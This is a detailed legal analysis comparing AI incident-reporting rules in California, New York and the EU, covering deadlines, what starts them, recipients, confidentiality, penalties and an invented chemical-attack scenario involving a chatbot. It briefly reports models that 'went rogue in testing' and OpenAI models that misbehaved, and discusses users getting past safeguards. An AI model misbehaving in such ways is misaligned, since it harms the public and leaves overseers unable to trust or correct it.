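On 7 December, California senators introduced a package of bills that would create safety standards, require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The same day, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned Cal OES about the Hugging Face hack, introduced AB 1, which her office presented in *ASSURE Act* (2026). The bills are at the start of the legislative process, and SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident remains in force.

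New York might be able to require developers to report stolen weights without a new bill, because its office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Developers could challenge such a rule in court by arguing that the legislature deliberately limited reports of theft to cases in which someone died or was injured.

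## When the deadline starts and how long it runs

When an event must be reported, New York gives a developer three days to report it and California gives fifteen. After a poisoning or an outbreak, this twelve-day difference may matter less than when the count starts, because a developer can take months to learn that its model was involved.

| Report | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
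| California, to Cal OES | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
| New York, to the New York office | 72 hours | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has |
| Both states, emergency disclosure | 24 hours | Discovering that such an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
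| EU Code, disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
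| EU Code, intermediate reports | At least every four weeks | The initial report, if the incident is unresolved |
| EU Code, final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |

The limits in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* apply only to providers that have signed it. Some attacks would come under more than one limit. If someone contaminated a city's water supply and a resident died, the provider would have two days to report the disruption and ten to report the death, so in practice it would have to report within two. A signatory can combine similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period for the first, so it could file fewer reports on the 12 unconnected poisonings.

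An incident counts as resolved under the Code once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider does not have to wait for a trial or the end of a police investigation. It has some control over when the 60 days begin, but it also has a reason not to delay, because it must keep sending intermediate reports until then.

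California and New York do not require a follow-up report. Under both statutes, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", so a mistaken first report could remain the only one on file.

### What the developer has to know

SB 53 requires reports within 15 days of discovering an incident, but it does not define "discovering", and Cal OES does not explain the word on its reporting page. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mistakenly wrote in its synopsis of the bill that reports were due within 15 days "of the incident", which would often be impossible after a slow poisoning, but it gave the correct rule later in the same analysis.

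A developer has normally discovered an incident once it knows what happened, even if its lawyers are still debating how to classify it. It may learn the relevant facts in stages. Police might tell it about a mass poisoning, its staff might find the suspect's conversations a few days later, and its scientists might take another month to decide whether the model's answers went beyond published information. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end, since all of these facts bear on whether the event is a critical safety incident, but that reading of "discovered" is too demanding.

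A developer that should have known, but did not, has a stronger case. California's time limit for medical malpractice suits runs from when a patient "discovers, or through the use of reasonable diligence should have discovered" the injury, but SB 53 has no such wording. California courts sometimes treat having reason to suspect something as discovering it, but they developed that approach for people deciding whether to sue and might not extend it to a company facing a penalty.

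New York's law leaves less room for this dispute. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the second test as forming a reasonable belief, but the statute is stricter. The test depends on which facts the developer has learned, so a company cannot gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

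The section does not specify which starting point applies if a developer learns the facts a week before it makes the determination. It must be the earlier one, since a developer that could choose the later date could always ignore the reasonable-belief test. Illinois's 2026 law on frontier models uses only the reasonable-belief test, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so the problem does not arise there.

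The Code's wording is more awkward because it uses one test for whether to report and another for when the deadline starts. A signatory must report if it reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm, but its time runs from when it becomes "aware of the involvement" of the model, and a model can be involved without having caused the harm. A provider that finds a poisoner's conversations about the poison knows that its model was involved, so after a death it has ten days to report, even if it only suspects that the advice made a difference.

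It is less clear how sure the provider must be that its model was involved. Police might say only that a suspect had used "a chatbot". The EU's data protection rules also start the deadline when a company becomes aware of a data breach. Regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they allow a short investigation first. By that standard, a provider could take a few days to check whether the suspect had an account, but it could not wait for a full study of what the suspect would have done without the model.

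Under the Code, the deadline for reporting a death can pass before the victim dies. A provider that learns its model helped to poison a man who is now in hospital has 15 days to report. If he dies on the twelfth day, the ten-day limit for a death has already passed, because both limits run from when the provider learned of its model's role. The Code's exception for "exceptional circumstances" should cover this, but a provider can avoid the question by reporting every serious poisoning within ten days.

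### Why the developer may find out late

A cyberattack often leaves traces on the developer's servers, as the Hugging Face hack did, but a chemical or biological attack happens elsewhere, to people the developer doesn't know. Some poisons take days to cause symptoms, and infections have an incubation period. Doctors may then treat the patients for a more common illness.

Even a large attack can be mistaken for a natural outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately made 751 people ill. Health investigators initially did not attribute the outbreak to an attack, and the attack was discovered only about a year later, after the commune's leader accused former aides and the police investigated. If a chatbot had helped the attackers, its developer would have had no reason to connect the outbreak to its product during that year, so none of the deadlines would have started.

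Police may also need a suspect before anyone can look for the conversations. The FBI took nearly seven years to name the scientist it held responsible for the 2001 biological attacks that killed five people in the United States. Once health officials had identified the agent, a developer with good records could sometimes find the conversations without a suspect, by searching for users in the area who had asked how to make it. Neither state's reporting provisions require such a search.

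By the time police have a suspect, the developer may have deleted the conversations. According to the Code's recitals, relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a signatory learns of an incident. Signatories must keep the documentation they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but that rule does not clearly cover an ordinary conversation that nobody had flagged. The state reporting provisions do not require developers to keep chat logs. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer never had a log of the conversations.

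The only copy may then be on the suspect's phone, and the start of the developer's deadline may depend on when detectives choose to share it. A search warrant could be enough to start New York's 72 hours if it identified the account and described a mass poisoning, even if only the company's legal department had read it. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a federal court can forbid a company to tell anyone about a warrant. A developer under such an order would have to ask the court for permission before filing a report that revealed the warrant.

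Casualties may also mount slowly. On the large-harm reading of the state definitions, a misuse case becomes a critical safety incident only with the fifty-first death or serious injury. A developer could know about the attack, the attacker and the model's role for weeks before its deadline starts, because too few patients have died or become seriously ill.

### Whether a developer can wait by not looking

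A company that hears a rumour linking its chatbot to a poisoning might be tempted to put off reviewing the suspect's account, because what it finds could start the reporting deadline.

This would be easiest to defend in California, where the company could say that it had discovered nothing, but American courts often treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as knowing it. In both California and New York, large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, must also publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they do not follow it. A company that had promised to look into credible reports and then ignored one could face penalties for that alone.

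In California, employees can also report a company for failing to meet its reporting duties. Those duties are legally binding, so whistleblower protections cover staff who do this, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An investigator whose manager had told her to leave an account unopened might be able to use the protections, although the company would reply that it had no duty to report an incident it had not discovered. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

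New York's reasonable-belief test only partly prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by avoiding the facts. If the police have described the attack, the number of victims and the contents of the suspect's chats, the developer has probably learned enough for the deadline to start running, and it cannot postpone it by leaving its own copy of the chats unread. But the test still requires the developer to have learned the facts somehow. A developer with poor monitoring, even deliberately poor monitoring, could argue that it had learned nothing, as could one whose software flagged a conversation that no employee ever read.

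The Code deals with that second company more directly by requiring signatories to check police and media reports. They must also commit resources to this work in proportion to the severity of the incident and their model's part in it. A signatory that never looked would breach the Code before any deadline had begun. The Code's recitals also make clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay the search.

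### The 24-hour warning

In both states, a developer has a shorter deadline when a critical safety incident creates "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". It must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the risk.

This duty applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, so in most misuse cases it cannot apply until people have been hurt. It could still be useful during an ongoing attack. If sixty people were seriously ill and the attacker had more of the agent, danger to one more person would be enough to trigger the duty, because the provision sets no minimum number of people at risk. It could also apply if a theft of model weights had injured someone and the thief was planning another attack.

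New York's law uses "discovers" for imminent risks but a reasonable-belief test for ordinary reports. A developer might therefore have learned enough to start the 72 hours for an ordinary report while arguing that it had not yet discovered the imminent risk. The more urgent duty would then require firmer knowledge, which would be strange. The most likely explanation is that New York copied the imminent-risk paragraph from California and rewrote only the one before it.

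Another uncertainty is whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report. In CounselStack's copy of the Californian statute, the 15-day duty is "subject to paragraph (2)", which contains the 24-hour rule. New York's 72-hour duty is likewise "subject to paragraph (b)". Lawyers have read this arrangement in different ways:

- **Two duties.** *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Wiley Rein alert, advises that a developer that has told the police must still report to the New York office within 72 hours. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, also treats the 24-hour disclosure as separate in its account of the similar Illinois law.
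- **One duty with a shorter deadline.** The Future of Privacy Forum describes New York's 72 hours as "shortened to 24 hours" in an emergency. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the Illinois deadline in much the same way. For California, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days "unless" there is an imminent risk, as the Assembly committee did.

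Most of these are one-sentence summaries, and their writers may not have been trying to settle the point. Wiley Rein addressed it explicitly, and its reading fits the statutes better. "Subject to" normally gives one provision priority over another where they conflict. These provisions do not conflict, because a developer can call the police today and file its report later in the week. If the call replaced the report, the agencies that collect these reports could miss the most dangerous incidents and omit them from their annual summaries.

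The other reading has some support, because "subject to" would add very little if both duties always applied. A developer should still make both disclosures, since the second takes little effort and a large developer that wrongly omitted it could face a penalty.

The emergency provision ends with the phrase "and as required by law", which probably means that the developer must follow any other legal rules on whom to tell and how. A developer could argue that the phrase requires disclosure only if some other law already does, but that reading would leave the provision with almost no effect.

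### Three days or fifteen

The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations over the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. By June 2025, when the legislature passed the first version, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly complained that the bill combined an extremely broad definition of a safety incident with a very short deadline. He expected "lots of unnecessary over-reporting" that would distract from the serious cases.

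Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents and that the first report would be short. He was right about the number, but the comparison is imperfect. *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big I New York, explains that the financial rule's 72 hours start after a company determines that an incident has occurred. That could be when its technicians confirm that someone has hacked its systems. An AI developer may have to start counting before it has confirmed anything, and the evidence may be in a hospital or a police station.

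Clark's objection is much weaker now that the March 2026 amendment has replaced the broad definition. Hardly any event will qualify, so a short deadline is unlikely to overwhelm the New York office with trivial reports. Anthropic still favours the longer period. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes that developers report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or facts that would lead them to reasonably believe one had occurred. This combines California's length with New York's kind of trigger. Anthropic's proposed definition is also broader than either state's, since it covers a theft of model weights that has injured nobody, and a longer deadline is easier to justify when more events qualify.

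The best argument for allowing 15 days in a chemical or biological case is that the extra time makes the report more accurate. Three days after a call from the police, a developer may not know whether the suspect followed the model's advice, or even whether the victims were poisoned. A hasty report could lead officials to investigate the wrong model. Supporters of the longer period can also argue that ordinary reports need not be quick because the 24-hour rule already covers emergencies.

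That last point would be more persuasive if the 24-hour rule covered more emergencies. It does not cover a case in which the known attacker is in custody but other people are using the same technique on the same model. The developer may not be able to identify anyone in imminent danger, but officials and rival developers would still want to know within days. The developer has usually lost time already because it heard about the attack late, and waiting another 15 days adds to that delay.

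Requiring a second report is a better way to ensure accuracy than postponing the first. The initial report in both states needs only basic facts and a short, plain statement, which a company can write in three days while saying what it does not yet know. New York's rules are weaker in making corrections optional. The state's office could fix this, since Wiley Rein notes that the office's rulemaking power extends to information after a critical safety incident. A compulsory update a few weeks later would bring New York close to the Code's system of initial, intermediate and final reports, but with an earlier first report.

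Legislators elsewhere have recently preferred the shorter period. Illinois chose 72 hours. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It allows 72 hours, whereas an earlier discussion draft allowed 15 days. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) called the change "probably a good call" after that week's news of the Hugging Face hack.

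The FRONTIER Act would displace the reporting requirements in California, New York and Illinois, so its deadline could become the only one for developers across the United States. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

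## Who receives the report, what it says and who may see it

A developer would report a mass poisoning to California through a web portal that belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The New York report would go to the department that supervises banks and insurers, and the EU report to the European Commission's AI Office. None of the three laws names a public health or weapons-control agency as a standing recipient, so an official at the receiving office would have to realise that doctors or weapons inspectors needed to know.

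### What the recipients can do

The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, although their work ranges from research funding to supervision.

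Under Article 55, reports also go, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities. The Act uses that term only for the bodies that each country has chosen to apply the Act, not for police or health ministries in general. For a poisoning, the natural choice is the authority in the country where the victims are. European health authorities have an early warning system for serious cross-border threats, including chemical and biological ones, but Article 55 does not connect incident reports to it. The article also has no equivalent of the states' 24-hour warning.

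Cal OES coordinates California's response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. It also oversees the State Threat Assessment System, through which police and other agencies share intelligence. That experience would help in a chemical release, but Cal OES does not regulate AI developers. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires it to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them on. The Institute for Law & AI found that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The shutdown power that state officials recommended in November would need new legislation.

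The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the reporting work, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have sent the reports to the attorney general. Because of late amendments, legislators had no estimate of Cal OES's costs when they considered the bill.

Two people can probably read all the reports, because so few events qualify. Checking them is harder, because someone has to judge whether a model's answers went beyond the published literature, and that takes a toxicologist or a microbiologist as well as an AI specialist. Cal OES gained some expertise in AI policy when Michael Chen, who worked with Ziosi and others on the Carnegie Endowment's November paper, moved there.

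California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has most of the power to investigate, and the same budget proposal would give his department eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. Bonta did not need an SB 53 report to investigate OpenAI. He opened the investigation in September, after the Hugging Face hack, and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Cal OES had already told legislators that the hack fell below the reporting threshold.

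New York's office is newer still. Davis Polk described the office as "as-yet-unnamed" after Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and the law sets no deadline for it to have staff or rules. The office's duty to set up a way of reporting and developers' duty to report both take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer's 72-hour deadline would run even if the office had no portal yet, so the safest course would be to write directly to the Department of Financial Services.

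The office will have steadier funding than its Californian counterpart because, under the New York State Senate's bill, large frontier developers pay its costs in proportionate shares. To operate a frontier model in the state, they must also file a disclosure statement that names their owners and three contact people, whom the office could call in an emergency.

The recipient of the 24-hour warning depends on the incident. Both states require the developer to warn an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and give police and public safety agencies with jurisdiction as examples. For an attack in progress, that could be the local police or the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. The list is open-ended, so a health department could also qualify. This is the only part of the three laws under which a developer might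 report directly to a health department. But the developer has to choose the authority within a day, and neither law requires that authority to tell the state's AI office.

### Four items or nine

California and New York require the same four items in an incident report:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
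4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the name of the model, the number of victims, the developer's response or whether the police know. A sensible developer would put most of this in the plain statement, but could leave some out and still cover all four items. Members of the public use the same list, although an outsider will rarely know whether the incident involved internal use.

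The EU template follows the nine items in the Code. act legal explains that the first seven belong in the initial report and that a provider must record any gaps in what it knows. The last two can wait until the final report.

| Item in the EU template | When it is due | Could it help another attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Initial report | No |
| The harm and who suffered it | Initial report | Rarely |
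| Chain of events | Initial report | Yes, if it retraces how the attacker made or released the agent |
| Model involved | Initial report | Slightly, if the weakness remains |
| Available evidence | Initial report | Yes, if the provider attaches conversations |
| Provider's response | Initial report | Slightly, if it reveals what is still unfixed |
| Recommendations to the authorities | Initial report | Rarely |
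| Root cause, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | Final report | Yes, more than any other item |
| Patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | Final report | Yes, if it lists tricks that worked |

Providers that have not signed the Code have more freedom over what they report, because the Act requires only "relevant information" about the incident and possible corrective measures. However, Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes the template as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 of the Act.

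The EU report is much more useful for prevention than the state reports. An official could learn from the four state items that a model had helped a poisoner. The EU report's root cause analysis should show which safeguard failed and why, and its monitoring data should show whether other users had got past that safeguard. The provider can also use the report's recommendations to ask the AI Office to warn other companies.

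The same items could give an attacker instructions, but the template leaves room to avoid this because it asks for descriptions of the evidence and the model's outputs. A provider could therefore report that its model had corrected a user's mistake in producing a toxin, but leave out which toxin it was and what the mistake was. The inputs are harder to report safely, because the template doesn't limit that part to a description. An AI Office specialist might also need the actual conversation to test whether a fix works. Letting the specialist read it on the provider's own systems would be safer than attaching it to the report.

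### Who else may see it

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. A journalist who asked for the report on a poisoning would have no right to see any of it, even the date. The exemptions cover only the government's copy, so a developer can still publish its own account.

Both apply only to reports submitted to the two state offices, but the 24-hour warning may go to someone else. If a developer emailed a suspect's conversations to a police department in Ohio, Ohio's records law would determine who could read them. Such laws usually protect open investigations, but a developer should still send the police only the technical detail they need.

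Cal OES and the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The statute doesn't require them to, although CalMatters wrote that legislators and the governor will receive the reports. County health departments, which investigate many of California's outbreaks, are not among the listed recipients. Cal OES could presumably warn a county without giving it the report, but the law would be better if it included these departments.

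When Californian officials pass a report on, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they can still send it despite those risks. New York's office has wider discretion. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it may send reports to other governmental entities, which could include a city health department or another state. It "may consider" the same security risks but doesn't have to. It must, however, consider sending the report to New York's attorney general.

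California's rule on caution is better for a report containing dangerous detail, but New York has a better list of recipients. New York's exemption also expressly covers copies the state sends to other governmental bodies, although a state cannot exempt a federal agency's copy from federal records law.

California and New York both require their offices to restrict access to reports about a developer's internal use of its models, and California limits access to staff with a specific need to know. Neither state has the same rule for reports about a customer who used a public chatbot to make a weapon, though leaking such a report could be just as dangerous.

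In the EU, Article 55 applies the Act's general confidentiality rules to everything providers submit under that article. The Commission and national authorities must protect trade secrets and security interests, ask only for data they strictly need, and keep it secure. They can still issue warnings and exchange information, and can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

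The EU's law on access to documents has no blanket exemption for incident reports. The Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security, and it can usually refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation. But if only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest. It can also confirm that a report exists, as its spokesperson did after OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German wiki.

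### The annual summaries

The public will therefore depend heavily on the states' annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. The California state register's entry for its summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link. Both states' summaries must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents officials have reviewed, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

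This method works well when there are hundreds of reports, but the states define a reportable incident so narrowly that there may be only one, or none. Officials cannot aggregate a single incident, and if it was a mass poisoning that had been in the news for months, any description detailed enough to inform readers would also identify the attack. An empty summary could mean either that no qualifying incident had happened or that nobody had reported one.

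New York's summary could be more informative, because its office must add recommended changes to the law and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Article 55 does not require the AI Office to publish an annual summary.

### Penalties for not reporting

The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

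In the EU the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times the Californian maximum. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It also considers the gravity and duration of the breach, so a report that was two days late would be unlikely to lead to a fine near the maximum.

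A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under state law. It is 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue, which might expect to lose far more from the publicity after a poisoning. The state fines are too small to outweigh that expected loss, and they matter mainly because a penalty case would make the failure public. California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is also small. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at no more than $10,000, although the employee could also sue.

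New York charges a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement. The state has no daily charge for a missing incident report, so the law gives a developer little further reason to hurry once the deadline has passed.

### Whether a report can hurt the company that files it

The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The AI Office could still use the facts in a report to open an investigation, for example if they showed that a provider had known about a failed safeguard for six months. In competition cases, EU courts have long held that the Commission can make a company provide facts but cannot force it to admit a breach, and the same distinction would make sense here.

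Victims could also use the facts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets national courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for confidential information. A provider could ask a court to protect its report, but the Commission's statement would not by itself keep the report out of the case.

Neither state has an equivalent of the Commission's statement, and the state form is riskier to fill in. In a misuse case, a developer can explain most directly why the incident qualifies by saying that a foreseeable risk materialised and that the model materially contributed to the deaths. A lawyer for the victims' families would want to prove almost exactly that in a negligence suit, and American courts generally let one side use the other's own statements against it. The exemptions from public-records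 laws would not stop the lawyer from asking for the report during the lawsuit.

The developer can limit the damage from reporting by writing that the incident may qualify and that it is reporting as a precaution. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible, so a developer that reports a poisoning can still argue that the poisoner was responsible. The law creates no new right for private people to sue over violations, but it does not change their existing rights.

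Congress gave companies more protection when they report cyberattacks. Under a 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure, nobody can use a company's mandatory incident report as evidence in court or obtain it through a lawsuit, although the underlying facts remain available. A similar rule would suit SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A poisoned family could still get the chat logs and question the company's engineers, and the company's lawyers would lose one good reason to decide that an uncertain case need not be reported.

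### How much the public should learn

Critics of SB 53 object that even a perfectly enforced reporting law would leave the public uninformed. CalMatters pointed out that nobody outside government can request the reports and that the annual summary will not identify the models involved. KQED asked how often models had gone rogue in testing at companies that "decided not to mention it". Because the reports are secret, only the officials who receive them could learn the answer from them.

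Outside experts have had to rely on the companies' cooperation. Mission Local noted that independent researchers could study the recent hacks only because OpenAI chose to give them access. According to Duball, OpenAI later fired three safety employees over allegations that they had shared confidential information with outside evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. An outside biologist who wanted to study how a chatbot had helped a poisoner would have no right to the official report and no access except by invitation. Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had studied regularly produced incident reports.

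The victims may not be told either, because none of the three reporting duties requires a developer to notify the people an incident has harmed. OpenAI said in September that it had notified 100 outside organisations after its models misbehaved, but the family of someone who was poisoned might learn only at the criminal trial that a chatbot was involved.

The case for secrecy is strongest for chemical and biological incidents. Publishing most software flaws eventually makes everyone safer, because companies can install a fix. After a poisoning, an AI company can fix its model's safeguards, but people remain vulnerable to the poison. If the report explained how to make it, those instructions would still be dangerous after the fix, and anyone with an unprotected open-weight model could build on them. Publicity can also inspire imitators or warn an accomplice whom the police have not found.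 Companies may also write less candid reports if they expect them to be published.

None of this is much of a reason to withhold the date, the name of the model, the number of victims or whether the developer has fixed the problem. California and New York exempt the whole report from disclosure when they could have exempted only the dangerous parts, as the EU's rules on access to documents allow. A short notice, published once the police agreed that it would not harm their investigation, would give the public most of what the critics want.

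Outside experts need more information than a notice contains. The EU already has a suitable arrangement in the AI Act's scientific panel, whose members are independent of the AI companies and bound to confidentiality. California and New York could appoint a small group of biologists, chemists and AI researchers on similar terms. Both states would also need a way to warn other developers, since their laws allow officials to send reports only to government bodies.

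## How one attack leads to several filings

In this invented example, someone releases a chemical in an EU city on Monday 1 March 2027, killing two people and seriously injuring 60. The attacker had an ordinary account with a chatbot developed by a large Californian company, which has signed the EU's Code of Practice and also offers the chatbot in New York. On 5 March, police ask the company for the account's records. On 7 March, its staff read the conversations and find that the model gave the attacker substantial help. On 10 March, investigators confirm that the attacker used that help.

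If the attack meets the EU's definition of a serious incident and California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident, the company has to report it to all three governments. Neither state's definition requires the victims to be in the United States.

### The calendar

| Report | Due if 7 March starts the clock | Due if only the confirmation on 10 March does |
|---|---|---|
| New York office | 10 March | 13 March |
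| AI Office, initial report | 17 March | 17 March |
| Cal OES | 22 March | 25 March |

The EU deadline stays the same because, under the Code, the company has ten days to report a death, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Its staff learned this when they read the conversations.

Counting from 7 March is safer in both states. To claim the later date in New York, the company would have to argue that on 7 March it did not yet know enough for a reasonable belief. By then it knew about the casualties, the police's interest in the account and the help the model had given. It lacked only proof that the attacker had used the help, and a reasonable belief does not require proof. The argument for the later date is stronger in California, where the law does not define "discovering", but it would give the company only three more days.

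The police request on 5 March probably doesn't start any of the deadlines, because it shows only that the police are interested in an account. If the police had attached damning conversations from the attacker's phone, all three deadlines could start that day, and the New York report would be due on 8 March.

New York's limit is 72 hours, and 7 March is a Sunday. If staff make their finding at noon that day and the company's lawyers first hear of it at nine on Monday morning, 21 of those hours have already passed.

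The conversations might also show that the attacker planned a second release or had an accomplice. The company would then have until 8 March to warn an appropriate authority. The obvious choice is the city's police, or the FBI if the next target is in the United States. One call to the right police force could meet this duty in both states, although the company would still have to file its ordinary reports with them.

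The EU report needs updates. If the company files it on 17 March and the incident remains unresolved, intermediate reports are due by 14 April and 12 May. If it files on 10 March instead, the first intermediate report is due earlier, by 7 April. If the company finishes its corrective measures on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. act legal points out that the Commission's template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, so the company should write this at the top.

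### The same attack with one victim

Now suppose that the release harms only one person. The table keeps the other dates and counts from 7 March.

| What happened | AI Office | Cal OES and the New York office |
|---|---|---|
| One person died | Report by 17 March | No report |
| One person was seriously injured | Report by 22 March | No report |
| One person died, but the release could have killed hundreds | Report by 17 March | Report only if a large risk is enough without large harm |
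| One person died, and the attacker used stolen model weights | Report by 12 March | Report on the original dates |

In the stolen-weights case, the Code allows only five days to report because the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach. California and New York again require reports because a single injury resulting from stolen weights is enough to trigger them.

If an attack causes one death and involves no theft, California and New York require neither an ordinary report nor a 24-hour warning, even if the attacker is still at large. The company can and should still call the police.

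The company would then have to report a failure to officials in Brussels that it need not report in its home state. It could send Cal OES a voluntary report, but a journalist might be able to obtain it through a public-records request. In CounselStack's copy of the Californian statute, the exemption from such requests covers "a report of a critical safety incident", which might not include a report on an event that does not meet the definition.

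### A first report that turns out to be wrong

New York's deadline falls on the day of the confirmation, so the company could learn something important hours after it files. The first report therefore needs to separate what the company has seen from what others have told it. For example, it might say: "Police have linked this account to the attack. Our model gave the account's user detailed help. We do not yet know whether the attacker used that help."

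Later evidence can contradict a report as well as fill its gaps. Suppose the investigators discover on 18 March that the attacker bought the chemical ready-made and never followed the model's advice. New York and the AI Office already have reports linking the model to two deaths. California has none, because its report is not due until 22 March, and on the corrected facts the company no longer has to file one.

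The company can correct the EU report in its next update, due by 14 April, though it should not wait that long. Both states allow amended reports about a critical safety incident, but neither law has a procedure for withdrawing a report when new information shows that there was no such incident. The company should still amend the New York report, because New York's office may already have passed it to the attorney general and could otherwise count the attack in its annual summary.

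An honest mistake in the first report should not lead to a penalty for a misleading statement. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the New York State Senate's bill exempts a statement made in good faith that "was reasonable under the circumstances", and California's law has the same exception. The exception would not protect the company if it repeated the original account to Cal OES on 22 March, four days after learning that it was wrong.

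### Different legal descriptions of the same attack

The company has to explain the attack to the three governments in different legal terms. It must tell the EU's AI Office how its model may have led to the deaths, and tell California and New York why the attack is a critical safety incident.

If the chatbot had only repeated a published handbook, the company could reasonably report the attack to the AI Office and decide that it did not have to report it to California, because only the state laws exclude public information. The two positions are consistent because the legal tests differ. The company could explain this in its EU report, since a lawyer for the victims might present the positions as admitting responsibility in Europe and denying it in America.

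Factual contradictions between filings are harder to defend. The company might tell New York in March that its safeguards had worked as designed, then tell the AI Office in July that a filter had been failing for six weeks. The July report would probably be more accurate because it would include a full analysis of the causes. But unless the company amended its New York report, the two governments would have incompatible accounts of the same filter.

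The states ask for the date of the incident, while the EU template has fields for its start and end dates. If the attacker began consulting the chatbot in January, one employee might enter January and another 1 March. Officials comparing the reports could then think they describe two separate attacks.

The simplest precaution is for the company to keep one record of the facts, with the source and time of each, and to draft every report from it. The legal reasons can go in a separate paragraph for each government. When a fact changes, the company can see which reports it has to correct.

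### When the police ask for silence

Suppose the police believe the attacker had an accomplice and ask the company to tell nobody about the account. None of the three reporting duties has an exception for such a request. California's data-breach law, by contrast, lets a company delay telling its customers if the police determine that a notice would impede their investigation.

The difference makes some sense, because a breach notice could reach a suspect, while an AI incident report goes to officials who must keep much of it confidential. The company can tell the police that it has to report and settle with them what to leave out. The state forms do not require the account holder's name or the evidence against him. The EU's initial report should include a chain of events and the available evidence, but the company can explain that the police have asked it to withhold some details, and supply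 them later in an update.

A court order is more serious than a request. If a court in the country where the attack happened forbade the company to reveal the investigation, even a confidential report to New York might break the order. New York's law provides that its duties "are cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", so reporting to Cal OES or the AI Office does not excuse the company from reporting to New York, and reporting to New York does not excuse it from obeying the court. The clause does not resolve a direct conflict between the reporting duty and the court order.

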